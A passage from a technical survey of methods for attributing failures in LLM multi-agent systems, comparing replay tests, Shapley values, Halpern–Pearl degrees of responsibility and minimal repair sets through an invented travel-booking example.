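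Applying the same repair at the wrong step would help distinguish between the two explanations. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this control and a placebo. REFLECT first diagnoses a likely error, then replays the run with a correction designed for it. If the run succeeds, the analyser compares the failed and successful versions to refine its diagnosis. REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods using the same analyser on all four benchmarks tested.

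Using the outcome this way should help when the first diagnosis is wrong, but it is less likely to reveal a second cause in a conjunctive failure. In the skipped-check run, correcting the price would make the run succeed and seem to confirm the diagnosis, so the analyser might never test the checker.

### When a test refutes a diagnosis

DoVer, the method of Ma and colleagues, tests a separate diagnosis for each attempt at the task within a run. An LLM divides the run wherever the agents made a new plan, proposes an error in each attempt, and turns the proposal into a change to the orchestrator's plan or instructions. DoVer then restores the run at that point and continues it three times. The result falls into one of four groups:

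- Validated: at least two of the three continuations succeed.
- Partially validated: fewer than two succeed, but at least two carry out the change and get more than 20% further through the task's milestones.
- Refuted: fewer than two succeed, and at least two carry out the change without making that much progress.
- Inconclusive: anything else, usually because the agents did not carry out the change.

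| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

In more than half of the 234 tests, the agents did not carry out the change, so it is useful to group these tests separately. In one, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool to do this. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three cases that had been inconclusive. The agents in these tests used GPT-4o, and a current model might carry out more of the changes.

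Some refuted diagnoses were clearly wrong. One was that the web agent had failed to find a file, but the agent had already opened it, and telling it to open the file again changed nothing. A diagnosis can also fail this test when the fault is real. In the wrong-date run, the agents could follow a price correction exactly and still book the wrong day. DoVer might then classify the price diagnosis as partially validated if finding an affordable flight counted as a milestone. Otherwise, it would classify the diagnosis as refuted, even though the price needs correcting.

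The validation rules also don't include a control that continues the run without the change. If two of three such continuations would succeed, almost any diagnosis would pass validation.

### Faults that hide each other

All these methods change one step at a time, so, like the but-for test, they can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the failure. With good corrections and enough reruns, they can find both causes in the skipped-check run. But in the wrong-date run, a strict test finds neither, because the run still fails when only one is corrected.

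Live replay makes it harder to recognise that a failure has more than one cause, because the agent may not repeat its later mistake. Suppose the tester corrects the price, and the booking agent then enters the date again. If it gets the date wrong 30% of the time, 70% of the continuations succeed. If the tester corrects the date instead, every continuation still fails, because the wrong price is already in the note. The earlier fault, the price, therefore appears to be the only cause.

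If the booking agent always reverses the digits of the date, neither correction ever works on its own and more reruns won't help, so the tester has to correct both faults together. To measure the price correction with the date fault still present, the tester can force the booking agent to enter 21 May again, if the continuation reaches the same step.

For 5 of the 62 runs in the experiment by Canale and Soulis, none of the 13 models found a single action that rescued the run. They explain that some failures combine several independent mistakes. Some of the five may also have needed a better correction than any model proposed. The other 57 runs may have had more than one fault too, since the agent may have avoided a later mistake when it continued after the correction.

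A repair can also succeed at a later step than the one where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or entering the right amount at step 40 could correct the refund. Replay supports both repairs, but the developer still has to decide which one would prevent similar failures.

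### Cost and irreversible actions

Testing every step takes a lot of compute. The 62 runs averaged 66 steps, so five continuations from each step would require 330 continuations per run. If each continuation covers half the run on average, together they use about as much compute as 165 complete runs, and controls would double that. REFLECT and DoVer diagnose the failure first and test only the suspected step, which takes much less compute but can miss causes that the diagnosis leaves out. CausalFlow's API calls cost about $85 for 555 repairs, or 15 cents each, but most of its tests used a predicted outcome instead of rerunning the agent.

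Replay also needs more information than an ordinary log contains. Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When records because they contain only messages, so they reran the tasks and saved the system's state at every step.

Actions that change the outside world are harder to repeat. If a replay returns the airline's stored confirmation without making the booking, the agent continues as though it has a ticket. A later attempt to change the date will fail because the airline has no such booking. Making the booking again avoids this but charges the customer a second time. Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and Canale and Soulis can repeat refunds safely only because their retailer is simulated.

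Even a step that only reads from an outside source can give a different result when rerun. In one SymTrace case, Wikipedia answered normally during the original run but returned a rate-limit error during the replay.

### Checking that the replay matches the original run

A restored run can differ from the original even when its saved state looks identical. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in 24 states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no LLM added variation. The restored run behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved state left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed all the differences.

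Five restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, and the final result never changed, so checking only the copies or the result would not have revealed the mismatch with the original run. Comparing a corrected continuation with an uncorrected one can still be fair if both start from the same restored state, but that state may belong to a slightly different run from the one that failed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that the papers on CAR, CausalFlow, DoVer and REFLECT do not report how often their replays match the original.

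Measuring how closely a replay matches the original run requires deciding which differences matter. Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code of 71 failed AppWorld runs in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, comparing the printed output, the database changes and the test results. With the documented settings, 42 replays reproduced all three. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised the number to 68.

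Most of the additional mismatches under the documented settings were harmless differences in the expiry times of login tokens. Liu and Lu let 25 such runs continue, and 24 produced the original database changes and test results. In four other runs, the printed output and test results matched the originals, but the databases contained different data. A developer who compared only outputs and test results would have accepted all four as faithful replays. Liu and Lu did not measure whether the differences would change the outcome of a repair.

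## Dividing responsibility among several causes

Replay can show that several steps each affected a failure, but the effects it measures can add up to more than 100%, so they don't show how much of the failure to assign to each step. The two main measures researchers use to put a number on each fault are the Shapley value, from game theory, and the degree of responsibility, from the theory of causation. They give different results even for simple failures with two causes.

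### The Shapley value

Imagine starting from a corrected run and putting its faults back one at a time until it fails. The fault that tips the run into failure can depend on the order, just as the gains in DCFA depended on the order of the corrections. The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. Let v(S) be 1 if the run fails when it contains only the faults in S, and 0 if it succeeds. For n faults, the Shapley value of fault i is

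φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(faults before i, together with i) − v(faults before i)],

where the sum covers all n! orders.

The Shapley value divides responsibility so that the shares always add up to the total, faults that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares, and a fault that never makes a difference gets nothing. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which uses the Shapley value to explain changes in data, notes that it is the only method that satisfies these three rules and a fourth about adding separate problems together.

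Two faults can be ordered in two ways. In the skipped-check run of the travel-booking example, neither fault is enough alone, so whichever comes second makes the run fail. In the wrong-date run, either fault is enough, so whichever comes first makes it fail. In both runs, each fault makes the run fail in one of the two orders, so each gets a share of 1/2.

The faults get equal shares in both runs, even though the runs need different corrections. Correcting either fault rescues the skipped-check run, but the wrong-date run needs both corrections. The same problem remains with more faults, because each of n faults gets 1/n whether the failure needed all of them together or any one was enough alone. The shares match because an order for putting faults back, read backwards, is an order for correcting them. In either direction, a single fault makes the difference in each order, so the average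 over all orders is the same.

In an error chain, the shares depend on whether the developer lets the correction of one error also correct the errors it caused. In the version of the wrong-total run where the booking agent compares the total with the limit, suppose that correcting the fare also corrects the total. The run then fails only when both numbers are wrong, so each gets 1/2. If the developer instead keeps the total at its wrong value after correcting the fare, the total alone decides the outcome. The total then gets the whole share, and the false fare gets none, even though it produced the wrong total.

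### A test with a known answer

CAR, Shah's replay method, includes a Shapley estimator that goes through the steps in random orders, fixing more and more of them at their recorded actions while the model resamples the rest. The value v(S) is the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions. Shah tested the estimator on an artificial three-step run that fails only if both of the first two steps go wrong. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about 0 to the third. The estimates summed to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

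Suppose a redrawn step goes wrong again with probability q. The run certainly fails if every step keeps its recorded action, and it fails with probability q² if the model redraws them all. The total responsibility to divide is therefore 1 − q², which equals 0.91 when q = 0.3. The remaining 0.09 is the chance that a fresh attempt would also have failed.

| Steps held at their recorded, faulty actions | Probability of failure |
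|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Either one | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Holding either step first raises the probability by 0.21, and holding it second raises it by 0.70. The average for each step is 0.455, so the two together get exactly 0.91. The reported figures leave between 0.01 and 0.03 for the third step, probably because of sampling error, since that step had no influence.

The table also shows why single-step effects add up to too much. Redrawing one step while the other stays faulty lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The effects of the two steps sum to 1.4 because failures that either redraw would have prevented are counted twice. If the model has already redrawn the other step, each effect is only 0.21, and the sum of 0.42 is too small. The Shapley total of 0.91 is the average of 1.4 and 0.42.

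CAR's single-step method overcounts even more, because redrawing the first step also redraws the second. It gives effects of 0.91 and 0.70, the two that added up to 161% in the skipped-check run. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) uses a four-step example to prove that, for the same reason, a step with no influence can have exactly the same measured effect as the decisive one.

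If either faulty step had been enough on its own to cause the failure, the total would have been 0.49 with the same q, and each step would have received 0.245. A developer who sees only the shares can't infer overdetermination from the lower total, because a conjunctive failure with q = 0.71 would give almost the same numbers.

### Halpern and Pearl's definition of a cause

The theory of actual causation, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl introduced in 2001, asks a different question: which events caused this particular outcome? It keeps the but-for test but allows the test to take place under a contingency, meaning a stated set of circumstances. In plain terms, a fault or group of faults is a cause of a failure if it meets three conditions:

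- The faults and the failure both happened.
- Under some permitted contingency, correcting the faults prevents the failure.
- The group contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing is not a cause.

The versions of the definition permit different contingencies. The original version allows other facts to be changed, with a safeguard against contingencies that would create false causes. In the wrong-date run, we can suppose that the date had been right. The outcome then depends on the price, so the price is a cause. By the same argument, the date is also a cause.

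Halpern's modified version, published in 2015, permits only contingencies that hold other facts at their actual values. The date was in fact wrong, so we can't suppose it was right when testing whether the price alone caused the failure. The modified version therefore makes the price and date together the cause, as it does with the lightning and the match when either could have started the fire. Halpern thinks the modified version arguably has the advantage of distinguishing overdetermined failures from conjunctive ones, and the original arguably has the advantage of calling each sufficient fault a cause.

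Holding facts at their actual values also handles cases where one error stops the run before another can take effect. If the bank refuses the €620 payment, the agent never gets a ticket for the wrong day. If we hold that fact fixed, correcting the price prevents the failure, so only the price is a cause.

The original version is more sensitive than the modified version to how someone draws the system. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) studies fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how component failures combine. Two fault trees can show a system failing under exactly the same conditions and still behave differently as causal models, because the original version also allows changes to the intermediate events. The modified version depends only on which combinations of component failures make the system fail.

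### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a number. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a given fault. Its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

or 0 if the fault is not a cause. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, every winning vote was decisive, so k = 0 and each voter has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 win, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

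In the skipped-check run, correcting either fault alone would have prevented the failure, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the wrong-date run, correcting one fault would have prevented the failure only if the other were also corrected, so each has a degree of 1/2. The degree of responsibility therefore differs between the two runs, while the Shapley value is the same in both.

Two further invented runs show that this advantage has limits. In one, the price and the date are both wrong, and the checker skips its check, which would have caught either mistake. In the other, the price is wrong, the checker skips its check, and the booking agent misspells the customer's name. The misspelling makes the ticket useless, and the checker never examines names.

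| Faults in the run | Corrections that rescue it | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, skipped check | Either one | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Price, date | Both | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Price, date, skipped check | The check, or both others | Check 2/3, price and date 1/6 each | Check 1, price and date 1/2 each |
| Price, skipped check, name | The name and either other | Name 2/3, price and check 1/6 each | 1/2 each |

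In these runs, 1 divided by a fault's degree is the number of corrections in the smallest repair that includes that fault and has no unnecessary corrections. From a degree of 1/2, a developer can tell to expect a second correction, but not which one. In the last run, all three degrees are equal, although every successful repair must include the name. The Shapley value ranks the name first in that run, but it gives the same three numbers in the previous run, where correcting the check alone is enough. To choose a repair, a developer needs the combinations in the second column, which neither measure provides.

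The measures also differ in how they treat a fault that never came into play. When Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's arrives, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. A Shapley calculation based only on whether the bottle breaks gives each of them 1/2. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a bank rejects all women and checks credit scores only for men. When a woman with poor credit is refused, SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, splits responsibility roughly evenly between her gender and her credit score, even though the bank never checked her score.

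A number between 0 and 1 can also express uncertainty. Chockler and Halpern call this the degree of blame, which is responsibility averaged over the situations someone considers possible. For example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman who fired the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an analyser's report of "research agent 50%, checker 50%" might mean that both contributed, or that only one did and the analyser couldn't determine which. Developers need to decide what to repair in the first case, but they need more evidence in the second.

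In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) applied degrees of responsibility to language-model agents that solve mathematics problems. Three solvers work in parallel, and an aggregator with a declared duty combines their answers. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the aggregator were causes, so a single-cause label would have left one out. The result depends heavily on the declared duties, since an aggregator counts as a cause when doing its duty would have prevented the failure.

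Du and Chen's full method had an error of 0.170 in assigning responsibility, compared with 0.223 for Shapley values and 0.589 for a language model naming one culprit. But the correct answers in this test were themselves degrees of responsibility, adjusted for duties. Without the information about duties, the method's error rose to 0.408, higher than that of Shapley values. The comparison is therefore better evidence that specifying each agent's duties helps than that one formula is better than the other.

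### Estimating shares from a recorded run

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, use Shapley values to help name one agent and one step. Their score for an agent is

Shapley value × (predicted outcome if the agent performs normally − actual outcome),

with a threshold that removes agents whose correction would not help enough. The second factor brings back the but-for test. In the wrong-date run, correcting either agent alone changes nothing, so both scores are 1/2 × 0 = 0, and the method discards the shares that the Shapley value had assigned. In the skipped-check run, the research agent and the checker tie.

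To find the step, the method describes each step by features such as its complexity, timing and consistency with the surrounding text. It then uses statistical tests to infer which steps influenced which (causal discovery) and ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the failure. On Who&When, it found the labelled step in 36.2% of the CaptainAgent runs and 18.2% of the Magentic-One runs, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% for the best simple prompts. But it named the right agent in 48.5% of the CaptainAgent runs, compared with 54.3% for one of those prompts.

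Removing the Shapley values lowered step accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs from 36.2% to 24.5%. However, Ma, Zhu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the benchmark for testing, about 18 runs, so one or two runs may account for the drop. When they used the diagnoses to repair 50 failed runs, the success rate rose from 15.4% to 37.8%, while random changes raised it only to 18.3%. This is good evidence that the diagnoses were useful, but it tests the whole method rather than the Shapley values alone.

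A different approach derives the shares from the text of one recorded run, without rerunning anything. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the points for which a grader gives credit in the final answer. Their procedure works as follows:

1. An LLM traces each point back through the messages to the statements that support it.
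2. A program lists the smallest groups of agents whose statements are enough to support the point.
3. It removes redundant groups. If agents B and E are enough, the group of B, C and E drops out.
4. It calculates Shapley values from the remaining groups and the number of marks for each point.

If agent B finds the key evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer directly from B's version, B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

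Jiang, Zhu and Zhu compared the results with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked independently, so the researchers could score every combination of them. On a scale of agreement with the exact values, where 1 means identical rankings, the new method scored 0.814. Removing one agent at a time scored 0.575, and asking an LLM for the shares directly scored 0.479. The new method needed 13.7 model calls per question instead of 95.9. It missed some cases where either of two paths was enough to support a point, which is the structure behind overdetermination.

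These shares measure contribution to the answer, but an agent can contribute little and still do great harm. In four other workflows with 50 cases each, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu corrupted one agent at a time and measured how far the score fell. The drops generally followed the shares, with an average rank correlation of 0.868 for medium and strong corruption. The exceptions included agents that added little content but controlled what the others did. The method would probably also give no share to the checker that skipped its check, because its approval adds nothing to the content of the booking, even though doing the check would have prevented the failure.

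### Dividing a financial loss

Shares of responsibility are most natural when there is a quantity to divide, such as money. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulates merchants' payments in which messages between financial systems arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. Fixed programs act as the agent, so every replay is exact, but the study includes no language models.

A Shapley calculation divides a loss among its causes, but it doesn't estimate how much repairing each cause would save. In one case, a program waited for confirmation of a payment that had already gone through, then gave up, and the merchant lost $28. Seven message faults had occurred. The calculation assigned $14 to a lost confirmation, $14 to a reordering at the bank and nothing to the other five. Because the loss required both faults, repairing either one would have saved the whole $28. If either fault alone had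 been enough to cause the loss, the split would have been the same, but repairing only one would have saved nothing.

Sharma tested the methods on 545 episodes with planted causes. The but-for test, which repairs one message at a time, identified a true cause in all 126 conjunctive episodes but in none of the 70 overdetermined ones, where no single repair changes the outcome. Shapley values identified a true cause in every episode of both groups. They may not reveal how the faults combined, but they give some weight to faults that the but-for test misses.

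A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed the loss to the agent in all 365 episodes where message faults caused it, for a total of $114,383.40. Sharma points out that this result was inevitable because the method could not identify a message as a cause. The dollar figure comes from the simulation, but the bias would affect any analyser whose list of candidate causes contains only agent steps.

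Before applying Shapley values to the messages, Sharma divides the loss between the agent and the infrastructure. Let L(p, f) be the loss of program p with the message faults present, L(p, 0) its loss after repairing them all, and p* the best available program. Then

L(p, f) = [L(p, f) − L(p, 0)] + [L(p, 0) − L(p*, 0)] + L(p*, 0).

The three terms are the effect of the infrastructure, the effect of the agent's decisions, and the loss that remains with the best program and no faults. They always add up exactly, but they assume that the messages are repaired before the program is improved. Sharma's results also let us calculate the effects in the opposite order, because the best program lost $31.37 on average and message faults added nothing to that. The table divides the average loss of $213.63 for a simple rule-based program.

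| Order of correction | Infrastructure | Agent's decisions | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages first, as Sharma does | 75% | 10% | 15% |
| Program first | 0% | 85% | 15% |

The Shapley value averages the two orders, which gives about 38% to the infrastructure and 48% to the decisions. Most of this loss occurred only because there were message faults and the program couldn't cope with them, so either improvement alone would have removed most of it. It is true that infrastructure caused 75% of the loss only if the program stays as it is. An operator deciding whether to replace the program would need the second row.

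The effects can also be negative. Message faults reduced one reckless program's losses by 6.8%, because the program sometimes missed a message it would have acted on too soon. Sharma therefore calls the results "signed allocations" rather than "shares".

### Reruns and the division into steps

An exact Shapley calculation requires the outcome of every combination of elements, and n elements have 2ⁿ combinations. Sharma's episodes had at most 12 faults, but the method still took an average of 280.1 replays per episode, compared with 8.4 for repairing one message at a time and 2.3 for finding a minimal repair set. Sharma concludes that the full calculation is worth the extra replays only when someone needs the division of the loss.

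For longer runs, an estimator has to sample the orders. The runs that Canale and Soulis replayed averaged 66 steps. With 100 random orders and five continuations for each combination, a run of that length would need 100 × 66 × 5 = 33,000 continuations, a hundred times as many as testing each step separately. Some combinations also make little sense. If the model redraws the flight search but the calculation keeps the later booking as recorded, the agent may book a flight it never found.

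When results are random, the analyst must also choose between reusing one stored result for each combination and taking a fresh sample each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) finds that reusing stored results guarantees that the shares obey the Shapley rules, while fresh samples can break the rule that the shares add up to the total. Shah takes fresh samples every time because reusing a stored result would make the estimates look more certain than they are.

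Finding Halpern–Pearl causes also takes a lot of computation. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) describes the problem as NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Its algorithms search for approximate answers, including in systems with random behaviour. Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random sampling.

Shapley shares also depend on how finely the log divides a run. Suppose a more detailed log records the copying of the fare as two steps, and correcting either one would have produced the right fare. The skipped-check run then has three faults that were all necessary, and each gets 1/3. The research agent's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although its behaviour is the same. If the log divided the copying into k steps that were all necessary, the agent's total would be k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 as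 k grows. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same effect when one data supplier poses as several.

In the wrong-date run, the same change to the log has the opposite effect. The date now gets 2/3 and the two copying steps get 1/6 each, so the research agent's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A developer who compares agents by adding up their steps' shares could therefore change the ranking just by changing the logging.

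Treating each agent as a single element solves this problem for a fixed set of agents, but the problem returns if the developer splits one agent into two. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) shows that splitting a group of data in this way can raise its total share. Degrees of responsibility are less sensitive to how contributions are divided. Du and Chen give each agent the highest degree among its messages and treat messages that must change together as one, so the number of messages an agent used doesn't affect the result.

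## Finding the smallest sets of repairs that rescue a run

A minimal repair set is a set of corrections that rescues the run when no smaller part of the set would. One run can have several such sets. Listing them shows a developer which combinations of corrections would rescue the run, information that responsibility shares leave out.

### Listing every minimal repair

Li, Song and colleagues, in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, give a definition that a program can test. Let C be the set of messages and actions that the developer can correct. To test a set S of them, the program replaces each one with a correct version and reruns the rest of the workflow several times. Let h(S) be 1 if the share of successful reruns reaches a chosen threshold, and 0 otherwise. If q is the largest number of corrections to consider, the target is

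F = {S ⊆ C : 1 ≤ |S| ≤ q, h(S) = 1, and h(T) = 0 for every T ⊊ S}.

The last condition means that no smaller set inside S rescues the run. This includes the empty set, so the run must also fail when the program replays it unchanged.

The result {{u, v}} contains one set of two corrections, so rescuing the run takes both and the failure is overdetermined. The result {{u}, {v}} contains two sets of one correction each, so either is enough and the failure is conjunctive. The paper's names for these cases, "Joint-AND" and "Alternative-OR", describe the repairs, not the faults.

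The list can contain repairs of different sizes. For the travel-booking run with a wrong price, a wrong date and a skipped check, the list is {{check}, {price, date}}. Restoring the check alone would be enough, but a developer might prefer to correct both the price and the date if rechecking every booking is too slow.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition of "minimal", a set with the fewest possible steps, which in this run is only {check}. It concentrates on failures that changing a single step can repair. Bonagiri and colleagues use "minimal" differently, ranking successful corrections of one step by how little of its text they change.

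Like the but-for test, a list of repairs can't always distinguish an error chain from a conjunctive failure. The list for the wrong-total run can be {{price}, {total}}, which has the same form as the list for the skipped-check run.

### How GCJR searches

Testing every combination takes many reruns, so Li and colleagues use a dependency graph to rule some out. Their algorithm, Graph-Constrained Joint Replay (GCJR), looks for repairs of one or two events:

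1. Replay the run unchanged to confirm that it still fails.
2. Follow the graph backwards from the failure and drop every event that cannot reach it.
3. Correct each remaining event alone, and keep each correction that rescues the run.
4. List the pairs of events that come from different agents and lie on separate branches, so that neither can influence the other. Both branches must lead to a later step that has at least two inputs.
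5. Skip any pair that contains a successful single correction, because it cannot be minimal. Test the other pairs and keep those that rescue the run.

In the paper's small experiment with language models, a planner divides an arithmetic task between two solvers, B and C, and an aggregator combines their numbers. The log also contains an audit message that has no effect on the answer. Li and colleagues corrupted the number sent by B, by C or by both. To test a repair, they restored the original number, reran the aggregator three times, and counted the repair as successful if at least two reruns succeeded.

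| Messages corrected | Run that needs both repairs | Run that needs either repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 reruns, failure | 3 reruns, failure |
| B | 3 reruns, failure | 3 reruns, success |
| C | 3 reruns, failure | 3 reruns, success |
| B and C | 3 reruns, success | Skipped |
| Total | 12 reruns | 9 reruns |

A run with only one corrupted number also takes 9 reruns, because one correction works on its own and GCJR skips the pair. The experiment had eight cases of each kind, so the average is (12 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 10 reruns. An exhaustive search also tests the audit message on its own, with B, and with C, which brings the total to seven tests of three reruns each, or 21 reruns in every case.

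With n events and r reruns per test, an exhaustive search for repairs of up to two events needs

r × (1 + n + n(n − 1)/2) reruns.

The runs in Canale and Soulis's experiment averaged 66 steps. At five reruns per test, a run of that length would need 11,060 reruns, compared with 330 for testing each step alone. GCJR would be practical for such a run only if the graph ruled out most of the 2,145 pairs of steps.

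### Results on simulated workflows and a small language model

Li and colleagues also simulated 120 workflows with the same four-agent layout and 6 to 14 correctable events each. In 30 of them, two faults lay on the same branch, which is outside GCJR's scope. Of the other 90, 30 had a single fault, 30 had two faults that both needed repair, and 30 had two faults where repairing either one was enough.

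The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method returned exactly the right list of minimal repair sets. "Nearby events" tests combinations of events that are close together in the log.

| Method | Simulation: both repairs needed | Simulation: all 90 cases | Average reruns | Language model: both repairs needed | Language model: all 24 cases | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
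| Exhaustive search | 100 | 100 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 | 21 |
| Single events only | 0 | 67 | 10.7 | 0 | 67 | 12 |
| Nearby events | 10 | 70 | 14.4 | 0 | 67 | 13 |
| Two highest Shapley values | 100 | 33 | 3,285.3 | – | – | – |
| LLM judge reading only the log | – | – | – | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| GCJR | 100 | 100 | 25.3 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

GCJR's perfect scores largely follow from its design. If a given correction always produces the same result, GCJR finds every minimal set among the single events and pairs it considers, and the 90 cases contained only such sets. The more informative result is that it needed about half as many reruns as the exhaustive search.

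Testing events one at a time also always misses a repair that needs two. The LLM judge could have named a pair, but it didn't identify any of the eight jointly necessary repairs. The paper does not name the judge's model. If it was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the very small model that played the agents, a current large model might do much better.

The Shapley ranking always returned two events, and correcting both rescued the run in every case. But this was the right list only in the one-third of cases that needed both repairs. When the run had a single fault, the second event was unnecessary. When either repair alone was enough, the ranking gave {{B, C}} instead of {{B}, {C}}. Returning only the top event would have given the right list for single faults but the wrong one for the other 60 cases. No fixed cut-off can work for all three kinds of case, since two faults get equal Shapley values whether the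 run needs both repairs or just one of them, no matter which.

### Repairs that GCJR cannot find

GCJR receives the correct replacement for every message it tests. Li and colleagues have these replacements because they corrupted the messages themselves, but a developer investigating a new failure would have to write them. If an LLM proposed three corrections for each message, in case some were poor, every pair of messages would have nine combinations to test.

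The search also stops at pairs, so it finds nothing in a run that needs three corrections. It doesn't find two necessary repairs on the same branch either, and it returned no repair in any of the 30 simulated cases of that kind. In the wrong-date run, GCJR would find the right pair because the research agent wrote the fare, the booking agent wrote the date, and the two branches meet at the payment. If the booking agent had used the fare note when it entered the date, the graph would connect the two errors and GCJR would not test them together. It would also skip the pair if the booking agent had made both mistakes.

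This restriction could exclude most pairs in systems where every agent reads the whole conversation. Each message can then influence every later one, so an accurate graph has no separate branches.

GCJR is also sensitive to missing edges. When Li and colleagues hid a random 10% of the edges, the share of cases where GCJR's list was exactly right fell from 100% to 55.2%. In 73.3% of the cases, the events that still had a path to the failure included at least one complete repair set, but GCJR could miss another set or the point where two branches met. Graphs inferred from real logs may contain larger errors, since different models infer different edges for the same run.

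In live replay, chance successes would also make some harmless events look like repairs. Suppose that runs succeed in 27.7% of reruns even when the event being tested is harmless, the rate that Canale and Soulis measured for unchanged actions. For about 19% of harmless events, at least two of three independent reruns would then succeed, and GCJR would list the event as a repair. It would also skip every pair containing one of these events, which could hide a real repair. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by setting the model's temperature to zero and using the same random seeds for every test. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) instead scores repairs by how much they improve on plain resampling.

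### Corrections that matter only in combination

In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested combined repairs on Telecom, a simulated customer-service benchmark. They replaced lasting parts of the agent system, such as its instructions, its support manual or a tool setting, with alternatives prepared in advance, rather than correcting individual messages. When they tested the replacements one at a time, 11.36% of the measured effects differed from zero, compared with 31.02% when they tested them in combination with others.

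Testing each replacement alone would therefore miss many effects. The increase shows that a correction that has no effect on its own may still matter once something else has changed. It doesn't show how many failures needed two repairs, because some of the missed effects were probably harmful.

Even so, one replacement was often enough. Yuan and colleagues trained a method that selects at most one repair. It rescued 52 of 83 failed tasks and broke only one of the 31 that had succeeded. A team with limited time could reasonably test single repairs first and look for pairs only in the runs that still fail.

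### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

The search for minimal sets is much older than LLM agents. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) starts with a description of how a system should behave and an observation that contradicts it. It defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components that, if faulty, would make the observation consistent with the description.

Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits. With the inputs 1, 0 and 1, it should give a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it gives a sum digit of 1 and a carry digit of 0. Two of its five components, X1 and X2, determine the sum digit, so at least one of them must be faulty. The wrong carry digit means at least one of X1, A2 and O1 must be faulty. Reiter calls {X1, X2} and {X1, A2, O1} conflict sets.

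A diagnosis must be a hitting set, meaning that it contains at least one component from every conflict set. The minimal hitting sets here are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}, so the circuit has three possible diagnoses. Reiter's algorithm searches for small diagnoses first and stops extending any set that already contains one, much as GCJR skips pairs that contain a successful single repair. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected the algorithm because it could miss some diagnoses.

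Reiter's list of diagnoses and a list of minimal repair sets have the same form but different meanings. The three diagnoses are competing explanations of one faulty circuit, and an engineer needs more measurements to choose between them. In the skipped-check run, both faults are real and correcting either one rescues the run, so the two repair sets are alternative repairs. An analyser that returns several sets must therefore label them as either possible explanations or alternative repairs.

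Hitting sets also show why "and" and "or" swap between faults and repairs. A repair must correct at least one fault in every minimal group of faults that is enough to make the run fail. The minimal repair sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of those groups, as long as no correction does new damage. The wrong-date run has two groups, {price} and {date}. Either fault alone makes the run fail, so the repair must correct both. The skipped-check run has one group, {price, check}. It fails only when both faults are present, so correcting either one is enough.

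### Delta debugging

Delta debugging finds one small group of causes by repeatedly removing parts of a failing test. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describe the procedure for a program that fails on a long input:

1. Divide the input into two parts and test each alone. If one part still causes the failure, discard the other and start again with what is left.
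2. If neither part causes the failure, divide the input into smaller parts. Test each part alone, and then test the input with each part removed.
3. Keep any smaller input that still fails. Stop when removing any single element makes the failure disappear.

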